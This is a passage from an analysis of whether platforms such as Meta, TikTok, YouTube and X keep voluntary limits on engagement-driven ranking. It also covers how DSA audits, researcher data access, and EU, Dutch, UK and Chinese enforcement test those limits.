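George Volichenko worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023. The team wanted "take a break", a prompt to stop scrolling, to be on by default for younger teenagers, because far more people use a feature when it is already on than when they have to turn it on. Management refused. Volichenko testified that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", meaning the metrics for how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over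 safety feature*).

Volichenko's account and Zuckerberg's can both be true. Meta could have removed time spent from its teams' goals but kept it in its launch tests. Engineers would then have had no target for time but would still have struggled to launch anything that reduced it. The evidence for this is testimony about one feature from Volichenko, a former employee who left unhappy with the company's values. Meta turned the prompt on by default for teenagers in 2024, a year after 29 states sued it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected at the trial to the focus on a single feature, saying that the company launches many and tries to improve them over time.

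Meta has also argued that it has little reason to maximise time. Tessa Lyons, a vice president at Instagram, told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the algorithm is not tuned to do so and that adverts become less valuable the longer someone stays. After half an hour, Lyons said, Instagram shows fewer adverts and has fewer fresh ones to offer (reported by MLex, 2026). Extra minutes may still bring in money. Suppose a user's first ten minutes earn the company 5 cents, the next ten earn 3 and the last ten earn 1. A half-hour visit then earns 9 cents, compared with 5 for a ten-minute visit, but three separate ten-minute visits earn 15. If Lyons is right, Meta gains more from frequent visits than from long ones, and a rule that limited only the length of a session would not address the stronger incentive.

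### Safety features with little effect on use

A limit can also last because it has little effect. In March 2023 TikTok announced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, who could enter a passcode to continue. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in October 2024, and the complaint quoted internal results showing that teenagers' average use had fallen from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 with the tool, or by 1.4%. The complaint also alleged that TikTok had judged the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust. TikTok replied that the state had picked misleading quotations and taken outdated documents out of context.

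The tool's small effect does not prove that TikTok designed it to fail, since people ignore many kinds of reminders. But the tool would satisfy a law that only required platforms to offer teenagers a time limit. TikTok could comply with such a law for decades while teenagers watched almost as much as before.

YouTube's case is more ambiguous. In 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", such as videos promoting phony miracle cures, as Scientific American reported at the time. YouTube's safety layers are extra steps that filter or demote harmful videos after the main model has made its predictions. Krüger, whose 2023 article Gamba and colleagues cite, read Google's engineering papers and concluded that YouTube had designed these layers in ways that limited their effect on watch time.

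A conscientious engineer would also try to remove harmful videos while losing as little watch time as possible, so the design alone does not show bad faith. Judging that requires knowing which aim the company puts first when the two conflict, and companies are unlikely to record this in published engineering papers.

Outside tests suggest that YouTube's recommendations did not push all users towards extremes. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a test in which researchers ran 360 automated accounts with six political profiles, and YouTube steered them away from the political extremes and towards moderate videos. The survey also covers work that found more recommendations from extremist or conspiratorial channels, particularly for users on the far right. Neither result isolates the effect of the 2019 change, which would require running the same test before and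 after it.

### Cleaning up the regulator's sample

In the cases so far, companies changed the limit or the product. Meta's handling of scam adverts shows how a company can instead change what a regulator sees. Godinot and colleagues mention this episode as a reason to hide an audit's questions. A Reuters investigation, carried by Carrier Management (2025) on 31 December, gives the details.

In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff learned that officials were checking on it by searching the Ad Library, a public database of its adverts. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams, searched for them repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and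 none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" that it used in the United States, Europe, India and other markets.

Stone, the Meta spokesman, said this was not misleading, because the company removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. Removing them is a real benefit, but it can reduce the regulator's count far more than the true number of scam adverts. If a country has 10,000 scam adverts and the regulator's keywords find 300 of them, deleting those 300 cuts the regulator's count by 100% and the true number by 3%. Meta's staff also wrote that they wanted problem adverts to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to reduce scams in general.

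Stone also cited a better measure, a 50% fall in users' scam reports over the past year. Users don't search by a regulator's keywords, so Meta could not have produced that fall just by cleaning up the library. But reports can also fall when people stop bothering to make them. Meta had found that in 2023 it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*.

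In the same documents, staff estimated that verifying all advertisers, the limit Meta was avoiding, would cost about $2 billion and could lose the company up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion based on 2024's total. In November 2024 they nevertheless drew up a plan to adopt verification voluntarily, partly so that Meta could set its own definitions and timetable. They meant to announce it in the first half of 2025, but the company postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. According to one document, which gave no reason, the leadership had changed its mind.

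For that same half-year, Meta limited how much revenue the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost the company. Platformer puts the limit at 0.15%, or about $135 million, and reports Meta's reply that it was not a hard limit. Another team cut problem adverts from China by about half. Meta disbanded that team after Zuckerberg weighed in, according to a summary of Reuters' reporting in Online Journalism Awards' *Meta's secrets to success*. The timing doesn't establish that Zuckerberg asked for the team to be disbanded.

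Taiwan got a different result by setting a penalty that grew with each violation. It first required verification only for financial advertisers, and gave Meta more time when it asked. When Meta still failed to satisfy the regulators, they extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to comply before the deadlines. Taiwan still fined it about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations.

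In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verifying advertisers cut scam adverts by up to 29%. The company recovered much of the lost revenue because its software showed the blocked adverts more often in other countries. A platform could not offset a ranking rule in quite this way, because a user's attention can't be moved to another country as an advertiser's budget can.

Jurors in Oakland saw an internal passage that described Meta as sometimes accepting a fine and sometimes complying "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that he did not remember whether the words were his. The passage matches the choice in Becker's model, in which a fine is one cost among others.

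### Limits that lasted

Some voluntary limits have survived for years. Since 2018 Meta has required political advertisers in the United States to prove their identity and show a US address. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. In November 2024 Meta's staff wrote that Google's approach was changing what the industry and regulators expected, so one company's restraint can make it harder for another to refuse similar limits.

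Facebook also kept two narrow emergency measures from 2020 after the election. It continued to demote videos from poor-quality publishers and exclude new groups from recommendations. The changes to groups that it is known to have dropped because of their cost were those that held back growth. Instagram's restriction on cosmetic filters survived in a weaker form. Meta had temporarily banned filters that imitated plastic surgery, then let users create them again but declined to recommend them. Zuckerberg defended the compromise as a balance between well-being and free expression, and said the evidence of harm had been unconvincing.

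Low cost does not explain every limit that has lasted, since Google's verification covers nearly all of its advertisers. No one knows how many other limits have lasted, because a safeguard that stays in place seldom leads to a leak or a lawsuit. So the public record probably makes voluntary limits look more fragile than they are.

Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta launched in 2024, may become the best test of whether such limits last. They restrict notifications and contacts, and Lyons testified that many of their features reduce the time teenagers spend. They cost Meta little for now because teenagers bring in about 2% of revenue by Lyons's estimate, and less than 1% of advertising revenue by Zuckerberg's. But young users matter more to Meta than their current share of revenue implies. A 2020 internal document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep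 coming back to Facebook, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). If Teen Accounts weaken that habit, most of the loss in revenue will come years later, when those teenagers are adults.

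## Audits and outside tests of platforms under current law

The Digital Services Act makes it harder for very large platforms and search engines to drop a duty quietly, as Meta did with some of its own limits. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Campaigners and academics also run their own tests, and since October 2025 researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data.

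### Who audits, and what an opinion means

The platform chooses its auditor. It also writes the first draft of the benchmarks for the audit, as Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, points out. EU rules let it hire the firm that already audits its accounts, which gives that firm other business to lose. In the first round, published in late 2024, EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

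For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, or declines to give one. The report goes to the European Commission, which decides whether to act on it. The auditor can recommend changes but can't impose them. The platform replies in an "audit implementation report". In TikTok's first reply, Fabbri found the same general promise to assess its processes repeated throughout, including in the part on recommender systems.

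Auditors follow a standard that grew out of financial auditing. They read documents and samples of code, watch procedures, interview staff, seek confirmation from third parties and sometimes repeat a procedure themselves. Solarova and colleagues note that these methods suit ledgers because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow.

A positive audit opinion on the systemic-risk duty mostly means that the platform had the required documents. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors largely checked whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some measure. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a launch needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular launch should have had one. A company that retrained its survey model on watch time could satisfy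 such an auditor with a written policy that retraining doesn't require a risk assessment.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the exception. It gave X negative opinions on the systemic-risk duty, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected the risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. X then replaced FTI with BDO.

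BDO followed the advice of its industry group, which in many cases advises auditors to give no opinion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. X's switch to BDO proves little by itself, because changing auditors is lawful and some other EU audit rules require it. But X could predict that BDO would give no opinion, because auditors in the same group had already withheld opinions on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

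The auditors justify withholding an overall opinion by saying that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. This protects them from being contradicted later, but it leaves the platforms that the Commission has most reason to suspect without an overall opinion. Facebook and Instagram received none in the second round for this reason. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that their addictive design, including their "highly personalised recommender systems", breached the Act (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

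### One duty, three tests

Article 27(3) requires a platform that offers several feed options to let users choose one and switch at any time. Solarova and colleagues compared how the first-round auditors checked this.

| Platform and auditor | What the auditor reported | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Recommendations changed when the auditor changed the options | Positive |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | The option existed and was easy to reach | Positive |
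| TikTok (KPMG) | Not enough evidence that the options worked properly throughout the audit period | Negative |

YouTube's auditor looked at what the system recommended but gave no figure for how much the recommendations changed. An option that altered one recommendation in a hundred could pass that test. Meta's auditor reported checking only the interface. TikTok got the worst result, but its auditor also applied the hardest test, so these opinions can't show which platform complied best. The public reports omit confidential annexes, and the auditors may have done more than they described.

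In an analysis first published with Ludovico Boratto in 2025, Fabbri compared the audit reports for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with what users could find in the apps. The controls differed only slightly between platforms, so the auditors' opposite opinions came mainly from different readings of the law. KPMG held that general settings, the non-profiled feed and filters that exclude content did not count as ways to influence the main ranking parameters. EY accepted similar controls as sufficient.

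Instagram's documents listed 442 signals and 55 controls across its recommender systems, and TikTok's listed 170 signals and 22 controls. Most of Instagram's controls were familiar actions such as muting or unfollowing an account. Meta claimed in its risk report that users could control how much "low quality" content they saw. Fabbri found no such control in the app or in the documents describing Instagram's recommender systems, although Instagram's auditor had given positive opinions on every part of Articles 27 and 38.

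### Why a test on one day misses drift

KPMG did catch one temporary lapse, in TikTok's Stories feature, which had lacked a non-personalised option for part of the audit period. An auditor can find a gap like this if it checks often enough or if the company keeps good records. If an option disappears for 30 consecutive days in a year, a single check on a random day has an 8% chance of catching the gap, while checks every 30 days are certain to catch it.

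Drift in ranking is harder to catch because the option to switch feeds remains. An auditor might confirm in February that switching feeds changes the recommendations. In April, engineers retrain the "worth my time" model on watch time. The following February, the next auditor runs the same check and again finds that the recommendations change. Both auditors give a positive opinion, since neither has to compare the feed with the previous year's.

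Small changes add up in the same way. If a platform launches fifty changes in a year and each makes visits 0.5% longer, visits end up 28% longer. A before-and-after test of any one launch would show only a 0.5% increase.

A platform's own explanations can also be wrong or missing, which is a problem for auditors who rely on them. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. Explanatory features available during that study had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper, so nobody could repeat the check. According to Fabbri, Facebook's page for listing the main parameters for recommended notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025.

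### Better marks in later rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 reports, finds that negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% in the second round of audits, published in late 2025. Negative opinions on the recommender-system duties fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% depending on the duty. Platforms did much worse on the systemic-risk duty, which has the best chance of catching drift in what recommender systems optimise.

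| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the main parameters (Article 27) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a non-profiled feed (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Some of the improvement is probably real, because companies had a year to respond to criticism. But the two rounds covered different sets of platforms, and X had changed auditors. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in presenting the system as effective.

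Auditors can test a duty directly or rely on the company's internal controls, such as automatic checks that a feed option still works. The same analysis found that no platform's controls over its recommender systems were mature enough for the auditor to rely on them alone. These controls matter for durability because they keep operating between audits. Many platforms also still gave too little detail on how they weighted their ranking parameters.

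One auditor gave a platform a negative opinion under Article 25, the ban on manipulative interfaces, for its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. An auditor can therefore challenge a profitable design, but this was the only negative opinion under that article among the reports KPMG analysed.

Platforms began publishing their third round of reports in late 2026, and some were still missing on 1 December. Most companies now measure their child-safety work against guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Auditors therefore have a more specific standard to apply than the text of the Act. The third round also brings the EU's code of conduct on disinformation into the audits, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* explains.

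Even under a clearer standard, a company can reject its auditor's advice. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected these arguments and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The case concerns age checks, but a platform could respond to criticism of its ranking in the same way unless the Commission stepped in.

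### Finding the non-profiled feed and keeping it

The high marks for Article 38 mean that nearly every audited platform offers a feed that doesn't use a profile, but they show little about how easily people can switch to it. YouTube, for example, has no single setting for this. Fabbri found that users had to turn off or delete their watch history, search history and other account activity, and the auditor accepted this as compliance.

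Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, complained that the feed not based on profiling was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram, and that both services went back to the profiled feed when a user reopened the app or moved between sections. A court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in October 2025. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened its own investigations into whether Meta's design stops people from exercising this choice (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026).

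Meta's auditor had earlier described the option as "directly and easily accessible". The auditor and the campaigners disagreed about how easy it was to find. An app that reset the user's choice after an hour would still pass a test of whether an option is available and easy to reach.

There are few reliable figures on how many people use these feeds, and Szymielewicz gives none for the claim that few do. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed when the study began. They were active American users who had agreed to take part in a paid study, so the share among all users could be much lower. The result still suggests that a chronological feed can attract a sizeable minority of users when a service offers one.

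Low use could also have several causes. Suppose 10% of users would prefer a non-profiled feed, but only half of them find the setting, and those who do get the feed on only one visit in five because the app keeps resetting it. The feed then accounts for 1% of all visits (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2), and poor design has cut nine tenths of its potential use. The company would record the same figure if only 1% of users wanted the feed but the setting was obvious and permanent.

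A poor feed also lowers use. Szymielewicz quotes a warning from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that this lets platforms claim that users prefer engagement ranking.

A company could separate some of these causes by making the choice permanent for a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users use the feed. Presenting the options more fairly would also help. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, calls on platforms to present profiled and non-profiled options equally. Some respondents to the board's consultation welcomed this (EDPB, 2026).

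### Tests that need no permission

Outsiders can test a product without the company's cooperation. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, published a test of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers with academic researchers and child-safety groups. They tried 47 tools using test accounts and judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, nine worked with limitations and eight worked properly. A feature meant to redirect teenagers who were viewing a lot of self-harm content never appeared, but a mode that silences notifications at night worked.

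Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools and how families use them. It said teenagers under its protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both accounts could be right, because counting tools gives each one equal weight, and a few strong default settings might protect most teenagers even if many minor tools failed. In its reply, Meta did not explain why a tool it had announced would fail when someone tried to use it. The tools that had disappeared matter most for durability, because an auditor who relied on old announcements would assume they still existed.

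In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends to each, which can show how recommendations differ between users. The Slovak research institute KInIT ran one on TikTok for ten days in December 2025. KInIT's *What do children see on TikTok?* describes pairs of accounts, one for a user aged 16 or 17 and the other for a user aged 20 or 21. Each pair had the same gender, location and interests (beauty, fitness or gaming) and ran at the same time of day. The researchers then sorted the videos into formal adverts, disclosed promotions, undisclosed promotions and non-commercial videos.

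The Digital Services Act bans adverts that target minors by profiling, and TikTok complied. But the Act's definition of an advert covers only promotions that the platform is paid to show, not videos in which a brand pays the creator. *The DSA's Blind Spot* found that these videos closely matched the interests of the accounts it studied, and that the profiling was five to eight times as strong as in the formal adverts shown to adults.

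This could have happened without TikTok planning it. A recommender system that learns that a teenager likes beauty videos will recommend more of them, and many beauty videos contain paid promotions. The rule still had much less effect than its wording suggests, because it restricted TikTok's advertising system while the recommender system continued to match commercial videos to children's interests. An audit that checked only formal adverts would have found nothing wrong.

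Solarova and colleagues, who work at the same institute, acknowledge that the scripted accounts used in sock-puppet audits behave more simply than people and that other researchers often struggle to reproduce the results. When an audit is repeated, a new trend among creators can also look like a change in ranking. Paired accounts help, because a trend that affects both accounts equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. But if TikTok drifted towards engagement ranking for everyone, that difference might not change either.

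The platform's internal data would give researchers a better chance of detecting that kind of drift.

### What researchers can ask for

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data. The first covers public information, such as posts and their view counts. Platforms have often made even this difficult to get. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers too little access. It had already issued preliminary findings that Meta's and TikTok's burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) treats these cases as evidence of structural faults in how platforms provide data.

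Incomplete data is especially damaging to studies that track changes over time. Suppose a platform's research tool returns 90% of the posts on some topic one year and 70% the next. A researcher who didn't know what was missing would record a 22% fall even if the number of posts had stayed the same, and could wrongly conclude that the feed had improved.

The second route, for internal data, opened on 29 October 2025, when detailed EU rules took effect. Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and must be studying systemic risks or how platforms reduce them. How well this works depends partly on the regulators' resources and coordination. MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026) surveys 14 coordinators on both.

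The rules' examples of data that researchers can request include records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, changelogs for content moderation systems, and the results of tests that platforms run before launching new features. A platform would therefore find it hard to argue that experiment results are outside the law altogether.

Platforms received no requests for internal data during the period covered by the second round of audits, according to KPMG. Auditors marked the part of Article 40 covering such requests as not applicable for roughly half the platforms. For the rest, at least 75% of opinions on each tested paragraph were positive. Those opinions covered procedures that nobody had yet used, so they can't show how a platform would respond to a request for sensitive data.

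For now, outsiders know little about the weights in the ranking formula. Instagram's auditor defined "main parameters" and "most significant criteria" almost identically, as the top predictions and the signals behind them, so Instagram could receive a positive opinion without publishing how much each prediction counted. Gamba and colleagues point out that outsiders also have no access to the software that chooses which posts to rank.

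Team goals and launch rules are even less visible. The EU's list of examples doesn't include them, although it isn't exhaustive. A researcher with complete experiment records could often work out these goals and rules. Suppose a platform tested 40 changes, of which 20 raised watch time but lowered survey scores and 20 did the reverse. If it launched 18 of the first group and three of the second, it was prioritising watch time, whatever parameters it had published. The researcher would need records of the rejected changes as well as the launched ones, and would have to rely on the platform to supply both.

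## Regulators' cases in the EU, the UK and China

Regulators can demand records that outside researchers can only request. The European Commission, which enforces the systemic-risk duty, has used internal documents in its cases against TikTok and Meta. By early December 2026 it had told both companies to change how they rank posts, but it had not issued a final decision against any platform about ranking.

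### How long the EU cases take

Most of the cases have reached preliminary findings, in which the Commission sets out the breaches it suspects. The company can then read the case file and reply in writing. If the Commission still sees a breach, it can adopt a final decision and impose a fine.

| Case | Opened | Latest result | Time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3.5 months |
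| X, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 24 months |
| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 | 24 months |
| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | 16 May 2024 | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 | 26 months |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | 33 months |
| X, recommender system | December 2023 | No findings announced | 36 months |

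The fine on X was the first under the Digital Services Act, and it did not concern ranking. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists a misleading paid checkmark and an inadequate archive of adverts among the breaches. The decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings (*Press-Release Governance*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). At that pace, TikTok would get a decision on rabbit holes in April 2028, more than four years after the case opened, and could then challenge it in court. Three years was already too slow in the invented example of a platform weighing a fine against drift.

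### What the Commission wants changed

The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system, but does not specify in the announcement how the ranking should change. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

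In July the European Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Taha (2026) reported in *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'* that Meta rejects the accusations.

No one can enforce "less engagement-oriented" without a baseline and a unit of measurement. Meta could cut the weight on predicted comments by a tenth, truthfully say that its ranking depended less on engagement, and later cancel the effect by retraining its survey model on watch time.

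The November findings against TikTok are much more specific and concern "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed recommends more and more videos on a theme such as weight loss or sadness because the user has watched some. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on preferences that users state, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*). Officials called the case their first direct challenge to engagement-based recommendation on a major platform and, as far as they knew, the first anywhere (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on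 TikTok violate its digital rules*).

The two sides disagree about what that control achieves. Officials said that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, and the Commission found that viewing time takes priority over a user's request to see less of something. This can happen even when the button works. In an invented example, one tap lowers a topic's score by 2 and each video watched to the end raises it by 1. If a user taps once and then watches three more dieting videos to the end, the topic's score is 1 point higher than before the tap.

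TikTok could reply that people who keep watching want the videos. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, that isn't true of the users the Commission is worried about, who watch things they would rather avoid. It may be true of most other users, and a feed that ignored viewing time could be worse for them. None of the field experiments described earlier tested such a feed for short videos, so outsiders can't say how much TikTok or its users would lose.

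This demand is easier to police than the one to Meta, because an inspector with access to the code could check whether viewing time is among the model's inputs. But TikTok could keep a signal for whether the user swiped away immediately, which is a cruder measure of viewing time. The Commission would have to decide whether its demand covered that signal and others, such as replays and the number of videos finished. TikTok's engineers could also keep choosing between compliant versions of the feed by how long users stayed.

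### Testing a sequence of harmless videos

Officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They argue that one "what I eat in a day" clip is harmless but hundreds in a row are not. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts, and combined this with TikTok's internal documents and data. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

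A test for rabbit holes has to measure the order of videos as well as their quantity. Suppose two users each see 300 videos, of which 30 are about sadness. The first user sees those 30 scattered through the feed, while the second sees them one after another. The share is 10% in both feeds, so a limit on the average share would not distinguish them.

According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok's own risk report doesn't supply such a measure. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a string of similar videos, but it doesn't report how much repetition they allow. It rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It supports the lower rating partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so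 those figures can't show whether dispersion works. For the tools that users operate themselves, TikTok reports how many people adopted them but not what happened to their feeds.

TikTok has been able to measure this. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with everyone else would have shown how much the changes reduced exposure. Control groups of this kind, called holdouts, have a serious drawback because the people in them go without the protection being tested.

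The Commission keeps its detailed testing methods secret so that platforms can't design their feeds to pass. This is a sensible response to Goodhart's law, but the secrecy is limited by TikTok's right to examine and challenge the evidence against it. Companies also need to know the standard they have to meet. If the Commission publishes a maximum number of similar videos in a row, engineers can design the feed to stay just under it. Without a published standard, though, TikTok can argue in court that it had no way of knowing what compliance required.

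### Why the TikTok Lite case was easier

The Commission's fastest case concerned the rewards programme in TikTok Lite, a separate version of the app that launched in France and Spain in April 2024. The programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment that the Act requires before such a launch. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily within two days.

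TikTok then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises binding 105 days after opening the case. Breaking either one now immediately counts as a breach of the Act, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). If TikTok brought the programme back, the Commission would only have to prove that it had done so, without proving again that points for watching videos can harm people.

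Anyone with the app can see whether it offers points. TikTok couldn't secretly relaunch the programme, since rewards only work if users know about them. TikTok also gave up little by ending it, because it was only weeks old and ran in two countries.

Outsiders cannot see a ranking objective, which earns money in every country and can change during routine retraining. If TikTok promised to stop maximising watch time, a user could use the app daily for a year without learning whether it had kept the promise. The Commission would also find the ban on circumvention harder to apply. A new points scheme under another name would plainly break the Lite commitment, but if engineers replaced watch time with the number of videos finished, the Commission would have to show that the new signal served the same purpose.

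The Commission could police its demands on infinite scroll and autoplay much as it polices the Lite commitment, because both features are visible. Visible changes can still have little effect, as was the case with TikTok's 60-minute prompt for teenagers. The Commission objects that users can easily dismiss both companies' time-management tools.

### X changes the system under investigation

The European Commission has been examining X's recommender system since December 2023. It extended the inquiry on 26 January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extension covers X's announced switch to a recommender system based on Grok, the AI model built into X, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

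X may have had good technical reasons for the switch, but investigators now have two years of evidence about a system the company is replacing. Findings about the old ranking could support a fine for past conduct, though an order to change that ranking would achieve little. This problem will be common if inquiries take three years and platforms rebuild their ranking more often than that.

Officials described the TikTok case as their first direct challenge to engagement-based recommendation, which implies that the X inquiry had produced nothing comparable by November 2026. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that in July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act. However, the breaches behind the 2025 fine did not involve ranking.

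### A Dutch court orders Meta to remember a choice

The Dutch group Bits of Freedom went to court over the feed choices on Facebook and Instagram instead of waiting for the European Commission to act. It complained, among other things, that both services kept returning users to the feed based on profiling.

On 2 October 2025 a judge in Amsterdam, in summary proceedings, ordered Meta to fix this for Dutch users within two weeks. Meta had to make the choice simple and direct, and preserve it when the user reopened the app. The judge held that a choice that does not last defeats the Act's purpose of giving users control, and that Meta had used a prohibited manipulative design. The matter was urgent because of the Dutch general election on 29 October.

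The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day up to a maximum of €5 million, which it would reach after 50 days. Meta's turnover in 2025 was roughly $201 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, so on average it took in more than the maximum penalty every half hour. However, the order covered only one small country, and Meta would have had to defy a court openly.

Meta said it would appeal. It argued that the Commission and the Irish regulator should handle such questions, because separate rulings by national courts would break up the EU's single set of rules. That is a reasonable concern for a company operating in 27 countries. The Irish regulator opened investigations into Meta's feed choices in 2026, too late to help users who wanted a chronological feed before the election.

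The judge could act quickly because the test was simple. A person chooses the chronological feed, closes the app, reopens it and checks whether the app kept that choice. Anyone can repeat this after every update, so a company would find it hard to return to the old design unnoticed. The order did not change the default feed or its objective, and it helps only people who choose the alternative.

### Ofcom's rules for children's feeds

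The UK's rules are more detailed than the EU's on what a child's feed may contain. Under Ofcom's code, riskier services should keep out material such as pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services should also give less prominence to some other harmful material, such as violent content, and let children signal that they don't want to see something. A company that follows the code counts as complying with the duties it covers, which gives firms more certainty than the EU's general duty to reduce risk.

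Ofcom also covers the tests that services run before launching a change, which few regulators do. Its proposal on safety metrics became part of its code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, and applies to services that already test ranking changes on live users. Engineers comparing two versions of a feed then have a measure of exposure to illegal content alongside the usual figures for clicks and time.

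The safety metric gives the team no reason to reject a version that raises watch time without changing exposure to illegal content. It could slow drift only if it measured something that engagement ranking makes worse, such as regret about time spent or long runs of similar videos.

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, compared with 6% under the EU's Digital Services Act. The fines it imposed in 2025 were mostly for missing age checks and unanswered requests for information. An official can confirm a missing age check, like the TikTok Lite programme, by looking at the service. These fines therefore give little indication of how Ofcom would fare in a dispute with a large platform over ranking.

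### China's campaigns

China's ban on algorithms that lead users into addiction took effect on 1 March 2022, and officials have enforced it partly through campaigns. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, ran one on algorithms from April to December 2022 and inspected large platforms. It ran another with three other government agencies from November 2024 to 14 February 2025, with targets that included feeds that narrow what people see and designs that induce addiction. Companies had to examine their own systems before officials checked the results.

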